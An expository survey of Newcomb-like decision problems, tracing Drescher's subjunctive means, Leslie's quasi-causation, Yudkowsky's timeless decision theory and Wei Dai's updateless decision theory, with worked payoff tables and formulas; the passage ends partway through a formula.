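*Good and Real* also has a version of the problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor simulates what she would do if she saw $1,000,000 in the large box. It puts the money there if and only if the simulated agent takes the large box alone. An agent can follow any of four policies:

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | What she finds | What she gets |
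|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Empty | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |

If the predictor instead had to fill the large box if and only if the agent would actually take one box, it could not follow that rule with an agent who follows the third policy. She takes both boxes if the large one is full and one box if it is empty. Under Drescher's rule, she finds the large box empty. As Drescher explained, the predictor forecasts only what she would do on seeing the million, so what she does on seeing an empty box can't prove it wrong.

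Now suppose that the agent sees the million. A CDT agent takes both boxes. So does an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), because she is certain that the million is there whichever act she considers. Drescher argued that the agent should still leave the $1,000. If she took both boxes, the earlier state would have been one that leads to taking both on seeing a million, and the predictor would have left the large box empty. This holds even though she can see that the box is full.

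To reason like this, the agent has to hold the predictor's rule fixed and, within the hypothetical, give up the fact that the money is in front of her. A critic would instead hold the money fixed and say that if she took both boxes, she would have $1,001,000 and the predictor would have made a mistake. Drescher conceded that his answer was too counterintuitive to defend decisively in a short talk. He observed that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, because those who reject it never see the million.

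Drescher said the theory in his book "could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". One way it must differ from ordinary EDT, as the transparent boxes show, is that the agent evaluates her acts without relying on everything she has observed.

A stranger case in the book involves two simulations and a random event. Drescher argued that the agent should give up the $1,000 even when she sees that the large box is *empty*, because her willingness to do so would have won her the million if the random event had gone the other way. He thought she should keep using the event's original probabilities even after learning its outcome, an idea that became central to updateless decision theory.

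### The Prisoner's Dilemma and ethics

Drescher's Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs that make defecting barely worthwhile:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| I cooperate | $99 each | I get $0, other gets $100 |
| I defect | I get $100, other gets $0 | $1 each |

Whatever the other player does, I get $1 more by defecting. Drescher stipulated that both players can find the correct solution, will act on it, and know this about each other. I can then reason that if I were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do here, so the other player would cooperate too. If I were to defect, so would the other player. My cooperation is therefore a subjunctive means to the other player's, although neither causes the other.

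Drescher justifies Hofstadter's superrationality differently. Hofstadter relied on the symmetry of the game, whereas Drescher treats symmetry as one of several things, including a simulation of the agent, that can make a "would be if" statement true. Drescher can therefore use one relation to cover both predictors and fellow players, which Hofstadter's argument could not do.

Drescher's argument also has Hofstadter's difficulty with impossible cases. If cooperating is the correct solution, a player who defected would not have solved the problem correctly. I could just as well say that if I defected, I would be making a mistake, and the other player would cooperate anyway. Drescher's conclusion follows only if I hold fixed that I solve the problem correctly and let the correct answer vary.

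Drescher went on to draw the ethical conclusion that the person I help need not be the person who helps me. My decision about whether to help a stranger may be symmetric to some third person's decision about whether to help me, so that if I were to help, the third person would too. This can hold even if nobody who could help me ever learns what I did, and even if I have already received the help, just as the agent with transparent boxes acts for the sake of a million dollars she can already see.

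Drescher noted that his view resembles the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. His version rests on the agent's own goals. She accepts an act whose effects leave her worse off overall because of what others would be doing if she were the kind of reasoner who accepts such losses. Clark described the result as an ethics grounded in enlightened self-interest, but admitted that he did not find the reasoning intuitive on a first pass.

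The ethical argument depends on a great deal of symmetry. A rich, secure person deciding whether to help a beggar is not obviously solving the same problem as anyone whose help she might need. Yudkowsky, who admired the book, thought Drescher was trying to get too much ethics out of decision theory.

Drescher named two gaps. He had no theory of the "would be if" relation, only cases in which he thought any good theory must give certain answers. He also had no satisfactory treatment of people who are only partly rational, though he hoped a weaker version of the relation would hold between them. With his payoffs, a weak relation might be enough to justify cooperating. If the relation can be expressed as a probability *q* that the other player's choice would match mine, cooperating is worth 99*q* dollars and defecting is worth *q* + 100(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above about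 0.505. But without a theory of the relation, nobody can say what *q* is for two real people.

### More than correlation?

Peter McCluskey agreed with Drescher's conclusions but not with his reasoning. In a review of the book, McCluskey (2009) described the subjunctive relation as something between a correlation and a causal relation, and could not see why it should count for more than a correlation unless it was causal. He proposed instead that one-boxing *causes* the money to be in the box, in a counterintuitive sense of "cause". He suspected that the puzzle comes from confusing the time when we make a choice with the later time when we notice that we have made it.

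The smoking lesion problem shows why McCluskey's question matters. In a deterministic world, if I smoked, the past would have been one that leads to my smoking, and most such pasts include the lesion. By the raised-hand reasoning, I would then seem to have a choice about whether I have the lesion, so I should not smoke. Most people who reject EDT do so to avoid this conclusion. A theory of subjunctive relations therefore has to explain why the forecast varies with my choice but the lesion does not, and the raised-hand example does not distinguish them.

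Wei Dai thought that Drescher's argument failed because it overlooked a difference in incentives between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A predictor gains nothing by misleading the agent about how closely its forecast tracks her choice. A prisoner, however, does best by convincing the other prisoner that their choices will match and then defecting, so each may have to work to check whether they will match. We can stipulate that a predictor sees through every deception, but stipulating the same about two players assumes that they have already solved much of their problem.

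This objection doesn't apply to Drescher's example, because he stipulates that both players are correct solvers and know it, but that stipulation also makes the example less realistic. Yudkowsky accepted that the incentives differ. He suggested that deciding to look for a way to defect might itself count as defecting, presumably because a player who reasons the same way would look for one too.

### Leslie's quasi-causation

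The philosopher John Leslie defended a similar relation fifteen years before Drescher's book. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), he imagines walking across a plain and coming to what looks like a giant mirror. He pushes against it and feels flesh. He is touching his double, who makes every movement he makes because the universe is symmetric and deterministic.

If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double kills one too. He does not cause the second death, since only the double's hand moves the second stone. But he can make certain that it happens, in the strong sense that if he were to throw, his double would too. Leslie called this *quasi-causing*. Unlike causation, it is reciprocal, because the double also quasi-causes his throw. It can also run backwards in time. If a predictor has a fast computer model of me, my taking the $1,000 quasi-causes the model to have taken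 a simulated $1,000 earlier, which causes the predictor to leave the other box empty.

Leslie's best argument is against the use of dominance. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma an actor is watching me and will try to copy whatever I do, with a small chance of failing. My choice then causes the actor's. I could still draw a four-compartment table showing that confessing is better whatever the actor does. Following the table would be foolish, so being able to draw one is not enough to justify dominance reasoning. A CDT agent can agree, because she applies dominance only where her act has no causal influence on the states. Leslie has to persuade her that quasi-causation matters for the same reason causation does, and he argues that it is just as good at guaranteeing results.

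Leslie went further than Drescher on imperfect matches. A computer replica of me might be wrong 8% of the time because its electricity supply is irregular or because it is a crude model. Leslie thought the cause of the errors made no difference to my choice, and that I could have strong reasons to stay silent in either case. He compared the replica with the actor, who might fail to copy me as often as 49% of the time. I could still have good grounds for staying silent, because a million minutes of freedom would be at stake against a thousand.

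Leslie's relation always requires a replica, however crude. Drescher's requires only that a certain "would be if" statement be true, so it can hold between his choice and the state of the universe a billion years ago, which contains no replica of him. Drescher had criticised Leslie's proposal, which he took to be that agents should choose as if they were also choosing for others with a similar causal structure. In August 2009 he raised the same worry about the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky had just outlined. The worry was that a theory in which the agent varies her replicas' choices along with her own may assume the answer to Newcomb's problem. Such a theory needs a justification for inferring "if I took both boxes, the simulation would have too" rather than "if I took both boxes, the simulation would have been wrong". The worry is greater when the match between agent and replica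 is only approximate.

### Metacircular decision theory

In the same comment, Drescher offered an alternative that he called *metacircular decision theory*. It starts from a difficulty facing any agent who knows that she chooses well. Suppose that one of her acts is worth 7 and another is worth 6. She considers the lesser act and reasons, "I always choose the best act, so if I chose this one, it would have to be worth at least 7." But she knows that it is worth 6. Her reasoning is valid, but it leads to a contradiction because it assumes a choice that she will not make.

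To avoid this, she has to set aside some of what she knows when she considers each act. If she sets aside the fact that she always chooses the best act, she sensibly concludes that the lesser act is worth 6. If she instead sets aside the lesser act's known value, she can conclude that the act is worth at least 7.

Drescher proposed that decision theories differ in which facts they hold fixed. A CDT agent holds fixed the laws of physics as they apply to the future and every fact about the past and present except her own internal decision-making. A fatalist also holds fixed the facts about the future, and concludes that choice is pointless. EDT does not specify which facts to hold fixed.

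A metacircular agent chooses which facts to set aside. For each candidate set, she works out which act she would end up taking and how well she would do, and she adopts the set that leads to the best outcome. She then applies the same test to that decision, and continues until another round makes no difference. Drescher also required the winning act to be consistent with everything the agent knows, since otherwise she might settle on the act worth 6.

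In Newcomb's problem she compares two ways of reasoning:

- She can keep the fact that she and the simulation work in the same way, and set aside what either of them chooses. She then takes one box and expects $1,000,000.
- She can keep her beliefs about what the simulation chose, and set aside the fact that it works as she does. She then takes both boxes and expects $1,000.

The first leads to more money, so she adopts it and takes one box. She now infers the link between her choice and the simulation's, whereas Drescher feared that Yudkowsky's theory had assumed it.

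Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), replied that an agent needs a decision theory to make this comparison. To say that one way of reasoning "leads to" more money, she must already have a view of what depends on her way of reasoning. Suppose a CDT agent starts applying the test at 7 a.m. She sees that if she becomes a one-boxer, predictors who examine her after 7 a.m. will fill the box, so she adopts one-boxing for those cases. But she calculates that no change in her reasoning can affect the box if the predictor examined her earlier, so in those cases she keeps taking both boxes. Applying the test again changes nothing. An agent who started from a different theory could settle on a different answer. Yudkowsky concluded that Drescher had found a test of reflective consistency, which checks whether an agent would keep the theory she has, but that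 the test could not yet determine which theory she should start from.

Drescher agreed that his proposal was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He still thought it useful to put rival theories in a common form, each with its own sense of "if", and to ask which sense an agent should use. According to Dai, Drescher later decided that both this proposal and the approach in his book were inadequate, and started again. In August 2009, Drescher considered Yudkowsky's theory the most promising of those he knew, including his own.

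## Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory

Drescher gave examples of what would be true if an agent acted differently, but no rule for working it out. In timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky proposed to get the rule from causal graphs by adding the results of calculations that nobody has finished, which ordinary causal graphs leave out. As in causal decision theory (CDT), an agent who follows TDT intervenes on a node in a graph and compares the consequences, but the node represents the result of her reasoning rather than her physical act.

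### What the theory had to fix

Yudkowsky wanted a single theory that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends taking two, and smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends refraining. He wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that many people had looked for something between CDT and EDT without finding it. But he claimed that if you could rewrite your own source code, you would make it choose one box and smoking.

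He also wanted an agent who would have no reason to rewrite herself. A CDT agent has such a reason. Before facing Newcomb's problem, she would make a binding pledge to take one box, which Yudkowsky regarded as a wasteful second best. If she could instead rewrite her whole decision procedure, she would end up with what he called a "crippled and inelegant form of TDT", which takes one box only if the predictor examined her after the change.

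Yudkowsky claimed reflective consistency for TDT only on problems in which the payoff depends on the type of decision the agent makes but not otherwise on the algorithm she uses to reach it. Newcomb's problem is one, because the predictor rewards anyone who would take one box, for whatever reason. A problem in which the predictor paid a million dollars to everyone who used CDT, whatever they chose, would not qualify. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) added that EDT and CDT agents would choose to imitate a TDT agent on a large class of problems if they had the option.

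### Two calculators

The argument for changing the graph begins with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know each calculator's exact initial physical state but have not worked out the answer.

Under *d-separation*, a standard rule for causal graphs, two nodes are independent once you have observed all their ancestors and none of their common descendants. You have observed all the ancestors of the two calculators' displays, so learning what one shows should give you no information about the other.

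If you learn that a calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you can conclude that a calculator on Venus doing the same calculation also shows 56,088, even before light could travel between them.

This can happen without any signal passing between the planets. If somebody on Earth seals matching slips of paper in two envelopes and sends one to each planet, you can open the first to learn what is in the second. Before you open it, you lack a physical fact, namely what the person wrote on the slips. With the calculators, you already have all the physical facts and are still unsure what 123 × 456 comes to. This is *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about the result of a fully specified computation that you have not carried out. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs a node for the unknown result, with an arrow from it to each display.

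Such a *logical node* also behaves like a cause when the calculators are unreliable. Suppose their transistors occasionally malfunction, and two calculators show 56,088 while a third shows 56,086. You would infer that the answer is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator made an error. You would reason the same way about a room's temperature if two thermometers agreed and a third gave a slightly different reading.

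The calculator example gives a good reason to use logical nodes when reasoning from one display to another. TDT also needs to intervene on such nodes, which means asking, for example, what the displays would show if 123 × 456 were 57,000. Nobody has to ask this to use a calculator. Yudkowsky needed such interventions because he treated an agent's choice, like a calculator's display, as the result of a computation, and the agent has not finished that computation when she starts to deliberate.

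### The procedure

Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". It goes on to include the output of every other instance or simulation of that computation. In practice, the agent does the following:

1. She draws a causal graph of her situation. It has a logical node for each computation whose unknown result matters, including the computation she is using to make this choice.
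2. She conditions on what she knows about the starting state of her own computation, such as her preferences and her beliefs about the problem.
3. For each available act, she sets the logical node for her own output to that act and recomputes everything downstream.
4. She outputs the act that gives the highest expected utility.

The second step deals with influences on the choice itself, such as genes, upbringing and lesions. These affect what she chooses by affecting which computation she runs. Once she knows which computation that is, they give her no further information about its output. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about free will in earlier posts, with TDT as their unstated background. Education and upbringing help determine which person is making a decision, but what that person decides is still up to her.

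As a formula, the agent outputs the act *A* that maximises

Σ_O U(*O*) × P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

Here *O* is an outcome and U(*O*) is its utility. The arrow □→ means "if it were the case that …, then …", and the agent evaluates this counterfactual by surgery on the graph. "Rest of universe" stands for the other facts she takes as given, including her own starting state. CDT has the same form, with "I do *A*" in place of "this computation yields *A*".

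"This computation" refers to the calculation that the formula describes, so the formula refers to itself. Yudkowsky proposed writing it with a "Gödelian diagonal", the technique the logician Kurt Gödel used to construct mathematical sentences that refer to themselves. Programmers use much the same technique to write programs that print their own source code.

Self-reference would cause an infinite regress if the agent tried to predict her output by running a copy of herself, because the copy would have to run another copy, and so on. A TDT agent avoids this by supposing that her output is *A* and working out the consequences, then doing the same for *B*. She then outputs whichever act has the better consequences, without needing to know beforehand which it will be.

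All but one of these suppositions are logically false, because a fixed computation with a fixed starting state has only one possible output. Hofstadter's symmetry argument also needed this kind of logical counterfactual. TDT evaluates one by performing surgery on the logical node, but this works only if somebody has already drawn the graph. In the 2010 manuscript, Yudkowsky describes the agent as evaluating expected utility *conditional on* her computation's output, which raises the question of whether she needs surgery at all.

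### Newcomb's problem

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier physical state has arrows to her present self and to the predictor's model of her. The logical node for her decision has arrows to her act and to the result of the predictor's simulation. That result determines what is in the opaque box, and the box's contents and her act determine how much money she gets.

A CDT agent intervenes on her act, which has no path to the box, so she takes both boxes. A TDT agent intervenes on the logical node, which has a path to the box. If the simulation goes wrong 1% of the time, she expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one. EDT gives the same figures, but she derives them from the path through the simulation rather than from a correlation alone.

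Yudkowsky also thought that ordinary surgery makes bad predictions. Suppose half of players find the opaque box full, and a CDT agent uses this base rate. She expects 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 from taking both boxes, but people who take both get only $11,000 on average. Surgery on the logical node predicts the right amount. The agent could improve her forecast by noticing that she is about to take both boxes and revising her estimate of what is in the opaque box, but she would still take both.

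### The smoking lesion

The graph for the smoking lesion has an arrow from the lesion to cancer. It has another from the lesion to the starting state of the agent's computation, because the lesion makes her love smoking. The logical node has an arrow to the act of smoking but no path to the lesion. The lesion may affect which computation her brain runs, but the result of that computation cannot give her a lesion or remove one.

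Once she conditions on her starting state, her chance of cancer is the same for every output she considers, so she smokes. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about chewing gum in a case he calls Solomon's Problem.

TDT thus gives the pair of answers that neither older theory gives. Yudkowsky mentioned brief, improvised chat-room experiments in which most people's choices fitted TDT better than CDT or EDT. He gave no figures in the summary, so the experiments show little more than that some people share his intuitions.

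### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players each get 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players run the same computation, the graph has one logical node with an arrow to each player's act. Each player gets 5 if that node is set to "cooperate" and 1 if it is set to "defect", so a TDT agent cooperates. A CDT agent defects because she intervenes only on her own act.

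The two players don't have to be duplicates. The essay *notes on can you control the past* points out that this kind of cooperation requires another instance of your decision algorithm, which is much smaller than your whole mind. The other player might make the same choice in this problem but have little else in common with you.

But players can also be alike in ways that give a TDT agent no reason to cooperate. Suppose two people tend to cooperate because the same teacher drilled it into them, but they decide by unrelated methods. Their acts are correlated through a shared physical cause. Once one of them takes her own starting state into account, though, that cause doesn't connect her output to the other's act. A TDT agent in her position would defect.

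The case is harder when two computations are similar but not identical. As with Drescher's relation, the right choice depends on how likely the other player is to match each output the agent considers. TDT has no rule for finding this probability either, and Yudkowsky listed "uncertainly correlated" computations among the cases he could not yet handle. In the manuscript's abstract, he promises mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but no section is devoted to that game.

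### The rule that Drescher lacked

Drescher's account could not explain why the forecast should vary with the agent's choice but the lesion should not, even though both are correlated with her act. According to TDT, only things downstream of the logical node vary with her choice, and these include the forecast but not the lesion.

The same rule explains the raised hand. Whether the universe met condition P a billion years ago depends on its physical state at the time and on what the laws of physics yield when applied to that state. Working out what they yield includes working out what Drescher will decide, so whether P held can vary with the logical node even though the position of every particle at that time does not. The lesion stays fixed because it is a fact about where particles are.

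This is an advance, but part of the problem is now how to draw the graph. Anyone who gives the agent and the simulation a single shared node has already assumed that they would still match if she chose differently, as Drescher suspected Yudkowsky of doing. The calculators provide some independent support for sharing the node, since everyone agrees that their displays are correlated and nobody can trace the correlation to an unobserved physical fact. A two-boxer can accept all of this and still deny that an agent should choose as if she controls the shared node.

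### A theory known before its publication

For some time, LessWrong readers knew TDT mainly by name. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky posted the theory's unsolved problems on the site before he had explained the theory there. One reader compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity.

Dai began *Towards a New Decision Theory* by writing that there was "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon, so he had decided to put together his own alternative. He then asked why Yudkowsky had not mentioned earlier that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, since that would have saved people a lot of guessing. Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients*, which he called a list of starting ideas from which a well-read person could reconstruct the theory. He doubted that writing a full account would be the best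 use of his time.

Complaints continued after the summary. A commenter in *What's the difference between an real artist and a poseur?* called the theory "vaporware" and told Yudkowsky that "artists ship". Yudkowsky replied that Dai and several others had understood it well enough from what he had written.

The 2010 manuscript is more than a hundred pages long. Much of it is background, with chapters on precommitment, reflective consistency and Pearl's causal graphs, and the timeless decision procedure comes near the end. There, Yudkowsky says he will delay the formal presentation because he wants to add further steps. One early reader looked for the formal presentation in the remaining pages and instead found a notice that the manuscript "was cut off here". A later copy omits the notice and has a complete bibliography. The formula in the 2009 summary therefore remained the most compact statement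 of the theory.

### Who draws the graph?

Yudkowsky estimated that TDT, properly set up, solved 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen. These included Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a stranded traveller must convince a driver that she will pay for her rescue afterwards. Setting up the theory requires a graph that shows which computations depend on which others, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no general way to construct one.

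Arithmetic shows the difficulty. 123 × 456 is 56,088, and 124 × 456 is 456 more, or 56,544. Suppose one calculator works out the first product and another works out the second, and you set the node for the first to 57,000. You could leave the second at 56,544, or raise it to 57,456 to keep the difference the same. You can't use surgery to decide until you know how to draw the arrows between the two products, and time order doesn't help because neither product comes before the other.

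The same gap affects predictors who do not simulate the agent. A predictor might study her reasoning and conclude from its general structure that she will take one box, much as a mathematician can prove what a program will do without running it. Yudkowsky listed computations that reason abstractly about other computations among his unsolved cases.

Yudkowsky replied that CDT is worse off, because its advocates treat the facts about what would happen if the agent acted differently as though they came "as mana from heaven", whereas TDT at least says how to compute some of them. He also noted that in philosophers' thought experiments the story supplies the causal structure. This is a fair reply to CDT's defenders, but it is little help to someone who wants to build an agent that can draw its own graphs.

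### TDT still updates

A TDT agent evaluates each output based on what she has observed. If she learns that a coin came up tails, she no longer counts what her decision would have earned her if it had come up heads. She therefore rejects some deals that she would have agreed to before the toss, as in the counterfactual mugging, the problem most closely associated with updateless decision theory.

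An agent who foresaw a problem like this would want to rewrite herself to keep the arrangement however the coin landed. TDT is therefore not reflectively consistent, and it needs the kind of precommitment that Yudkowsky had hoped to make unnecessary. He acknowledged in *Ingredients* that Dai and Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to LessWrong, might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

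### Dai's AI-submission case

In the comments on *Ingredients*, Dai described a game in which he thought TDT clearly lost to CDT. Omega has built two AIs that run TDT and cannot modify themselves. You submit a third AI, and Omega shows its source code to the other two. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither player knows which of the other two it is facing. As above, the players get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

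If you submit a CDT agent, each of Omega's AIs has a 50% chance of facing the other TDT agent, which will make the same choice, and a 50% chance of facing your agent, which will defect.

- If it cooperates, it expects ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5.
- If it defects, it gets 1 either way.

So Omega's AIs cooperate, and your CDT agent defects against them and gets 6. If you submit a TDT agent, all three cooperate and yours gets 5. You should therefore submit the CDT agent. This is the right choice even if you follow TDT yourself, because Omega's AIs read the code you submit, so your choice affects them by ordinary causation.

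The TDT agents may cooperate even when their opponent will probably exploit them. If each has a probability *r* of facing another TDT agent, cooperating is worth 5*r* and defecting is worth 1, so they cooperate as long as *r* is above 1/5.

Dai then supposed that the player had to play in person and could rewrite herself first. With high enough stakes, a TDT agent would change herself into something that defects. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent should defect without rewriting anything. Dai replied that the agent would rewrite herself to be indistinguishable from a player who had been a CDT agent all along, because Omega's AIs can read her code and would treat a TDT agent differently.

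Yudkowsky called the dilemma interesting but placed it outside the class of problems for which he had claimed reflective consistency. Omega's AIs respond to how your decision depends on theirs, not only to what you decide, so a CDT agent that defects and a TDT agent that defects face different payoffs for the same act. The restriction protects his claim as he had worded it but seriously limits it, because it excludes many encounters between agents who can examine each other's reasoning. Such agents are a central case for a theory meant to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

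He also asked how two TDT agents came to be in the game if the sensible choice is always to submit a CDT agent. Omega put them there. If every designer followed Dai's advice, the players would all defect and get 1 each instead of 5. A designer can gain by submitting a CDT agent only if her reasons for doing so are unusual enough that the other designers don't share them.

Yudkowsky suggested that this kind of independence might benefit a player. A player whose reasoning matches that of only a few others loses little by defecting, because only those few would defect with her. But she cannot get into a small group by deliberately basing her choice on random noise, since the players who reason as she does would have the same idea. And if all the small groups decide to defect because they are small, their members are reasoning alike and so belong to one large group.

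He also raised the possibility that the TDT agents might defect unconditionally against anyone who submits a CDT agent. You would then get 1 for submitting a CDT agent and 5 for submitting a TDT agent, so you would submit the TDT agent. But if a CDT agent were already in the game, defecting would give each of Omega's AIs 1 instead of an expected 2.5. Whether the policy makes sense depends on whether you choose your submission in response to it or the TDT agents choose their policy in response to your submission. Yudkowsky called this the problem of who acts first. He had no solution, and compared it to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken.

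## Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

Timeless decision theory (TDT) needs somebody to draw a causal graph, and its agent discards every possibility that her observations have ruled out. These two features caused most of its trouble. Wei Dai's theory has neither, and it was later named *updateless decision theory* (UDT) because it lacks the second. Dai arrived at it after about twelve years of work on puzzles about copies, memory loss and not knowing who or where one is. He was not repairing TDT, which Yudkowsky had not yet explained in public.

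### The puzzles behind the theory

Dai's *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, along with several problems about agents who are unsure of their own place in the world. Philosophers call reasoning about such problems *anthropic*. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalled that anthropic reasoning first led him to think in an updateless direction.

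The first item on the list is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Some people say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing. Others say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

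Dai was already discussing a similar puzzle on a mailing list in the 1990s. Suppose a man knows that someone will copy him in his sleep if a coin lands heads. He goes to bed giving heads a probability of 1/2. On waking, he can tell that he is the original. If he reasons that heads would have given him only an even chance of being the original, he now gives heads a probability of

(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

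In *Re: copying related probability question*, Dai (1997) pointed out that an onlooker would hear him give a probability of 1/2 at night and 1/3 in the morning. Yet the original would wake up as the original whichever way the coin landed.

In both puzzles, the agent can know everything about how the experiment works and still not know which person she is or which moment she is in. This is *indexical uncertainty*, another item on the list. Dai also wanted to know how to make decisions if all possible worlds exist, and how to design an AI whose goals concern the world outside it and not only its sensory inputs. He was unsure what a decision is. Before UDT, he had toyed with the idea that nobody can change the wavefunction of the universe, and that when you decide, you choose which of its branches your consciousness continues into.

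### Proposals from 1999 to 2006

In *consciousness based on information or computation?* (January 1999), Dai asked how to count copies of a mind. Two computers that independently run the same AI program should presumably contribute twice as much conscious experience as one. Dai asked whether this is still true if the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation.

A week later he proposed an answer that others later called UDASSA. Hal Finney, a contributor to the same mailing list, explained in *Summary of UDASSA* that it combines two ideas. The first is the *universal distribution*, which weights each string of bits by the probability that a universal computer would output it when running a random program. The second is the *absolute self-selection assumption*, under which you regard yourself as a random sample from all observers, weighted by the universal distribution.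 Dai came to think the combination was flawed. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he worried that an AI built on it could never accept that anything non-computable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He still considered it a "stepping stone" to a more general account of rationality.

In 2002 Wei Dai tried out an idea closer to UDT. Two copies of a woman, A and B, must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are.

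| | Chooses option 1 | Chooses option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | She wins a good TV | She wins a worse TV |
| Copy B | She wins a stereo | She wins a good TV |

She likes the good TV best and the stereo least, but she would rather own a TV and a stereo than two TVs. If each copy thinks she is equally likely to be A or B and values the prizes one at a time, each picks option 2, and the woman ends up with two TVs. If each copy instead regards herself as *both* A and B, each picks option 1, and the woman gets a TV and a stereo.

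Dai soon withdrew this idea. In *SSA and game theory* (2002), he imagined a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players have forgotten which player they are. Someone who regards herself as both players would cooperate, which Dai thought was counterintuitive. Under ordinary game theory, she should defect, because a player who expects the other to cooperate can cut her own sentence from a year to three months by doing so.

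Finney disagreed. In *Re: SSA and game theory* (2002), he supposed that the copies are two runs of one deterministic program, with even their random number generators in the same state. The copies must then make the same choice, so only two of the four outcomes are possible, and cooperating leads to the better one. He gave a similar account of Newcomb's problem. The experimenter runs the subject's program to see what it chooses, rewinds it, fills the boxes and runs it again. The subject can't tell which run she is in, and in the first run her choice causes the experimenter to fill the box. Finney thought this might justify one-boxing even on a causal analysis. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later said that Finney had come "pretty close to some of the ideas behind TDT".

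Dai's next attempt, *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure* (2006), treats the agent as a small mathematical structure inside larger ones. The agent identifies the structure that she is, finds the structures that contain it, and decides which of those she cares about. She deduces what each of her options would lead to in each structure, then takes the option whose consequences she prefers overall. She never has to work out which structure is the real one.

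Another member of the list, Brent Meeker, objected that Dai's agent seemed to be part of a structure and also to stand outside it, making decisions. Dai replied that the agent is simply a structure that makes decisions. She has to go through the steps of deciding because she cannot deduce her decision in advance. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, somebody could build an AI that applied it to itself and then did the opposite.

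### Counterfactual mugging

In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov posed a sharper test of these ideas in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). Omega, which is completely honest and can predict what you would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 after tails.

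Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. But you first hear about the game after the toss, so you had no chance to bind yourself to pay. Nesov also ruled out some easier reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics produces many branches of the universe, it landed tails in nearly all of them, and you can't justify paying on the grounds that another version of you is collecting the $10,000.

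Once Omega tells an agent who updates that the coin landed tails, she gives tails a probability of 1. Paying then has an expected value of −$100, and refusing has one of $0. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she refuses because paying causes nothing good. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she also refuses, because nothing she does can be evidence of heads when she already knows the coin landed tails. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* gives these answers for CDT and EDT and describes TDT's as undefined. But a TDT agent, as Yudkowsky described her, also updates on the toss, so she refuses too.

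A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can expect to find the million, but someone who pays Omega already knows that she will get nothing for it. People disagree about whether paying is rational, but Dai wanted a procedure that would recommend it without a special rule for such cases.

### The algorithm of August 2009

Dai said that he put his theory together from ideas circulating on LessWrong and a few of his own. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm can access its own source code, S. It receives an input, X, which contains all the AI's memories and sensory data, and must return a decision, Y, as its output.

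If S returns Y instead of some other output, Z, any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and run differently as a result. Dai calls these effects the *computational* consequences of Y. There are also *logical* consequences. Another program may not contain S, but may contain different code that always gives the same output as S, or the first bit of that output. The choice of Y also determines what those programs do.

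Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The AI doesn't know which program the universe is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each program has an *execution history*, a complete record of what happens when it runs. The AI's utility function takes a list of these histories as input, one for each program.

Finally, the AI needs beliefs about how each program would run if S returned a given output. It may be unable to work this out exactly, so Dai assumes it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that supplies probabilities.

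Dai described the algorithm in prose. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote it as a formula. On receiving input X, the algorithm calculates for each possible output Y

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

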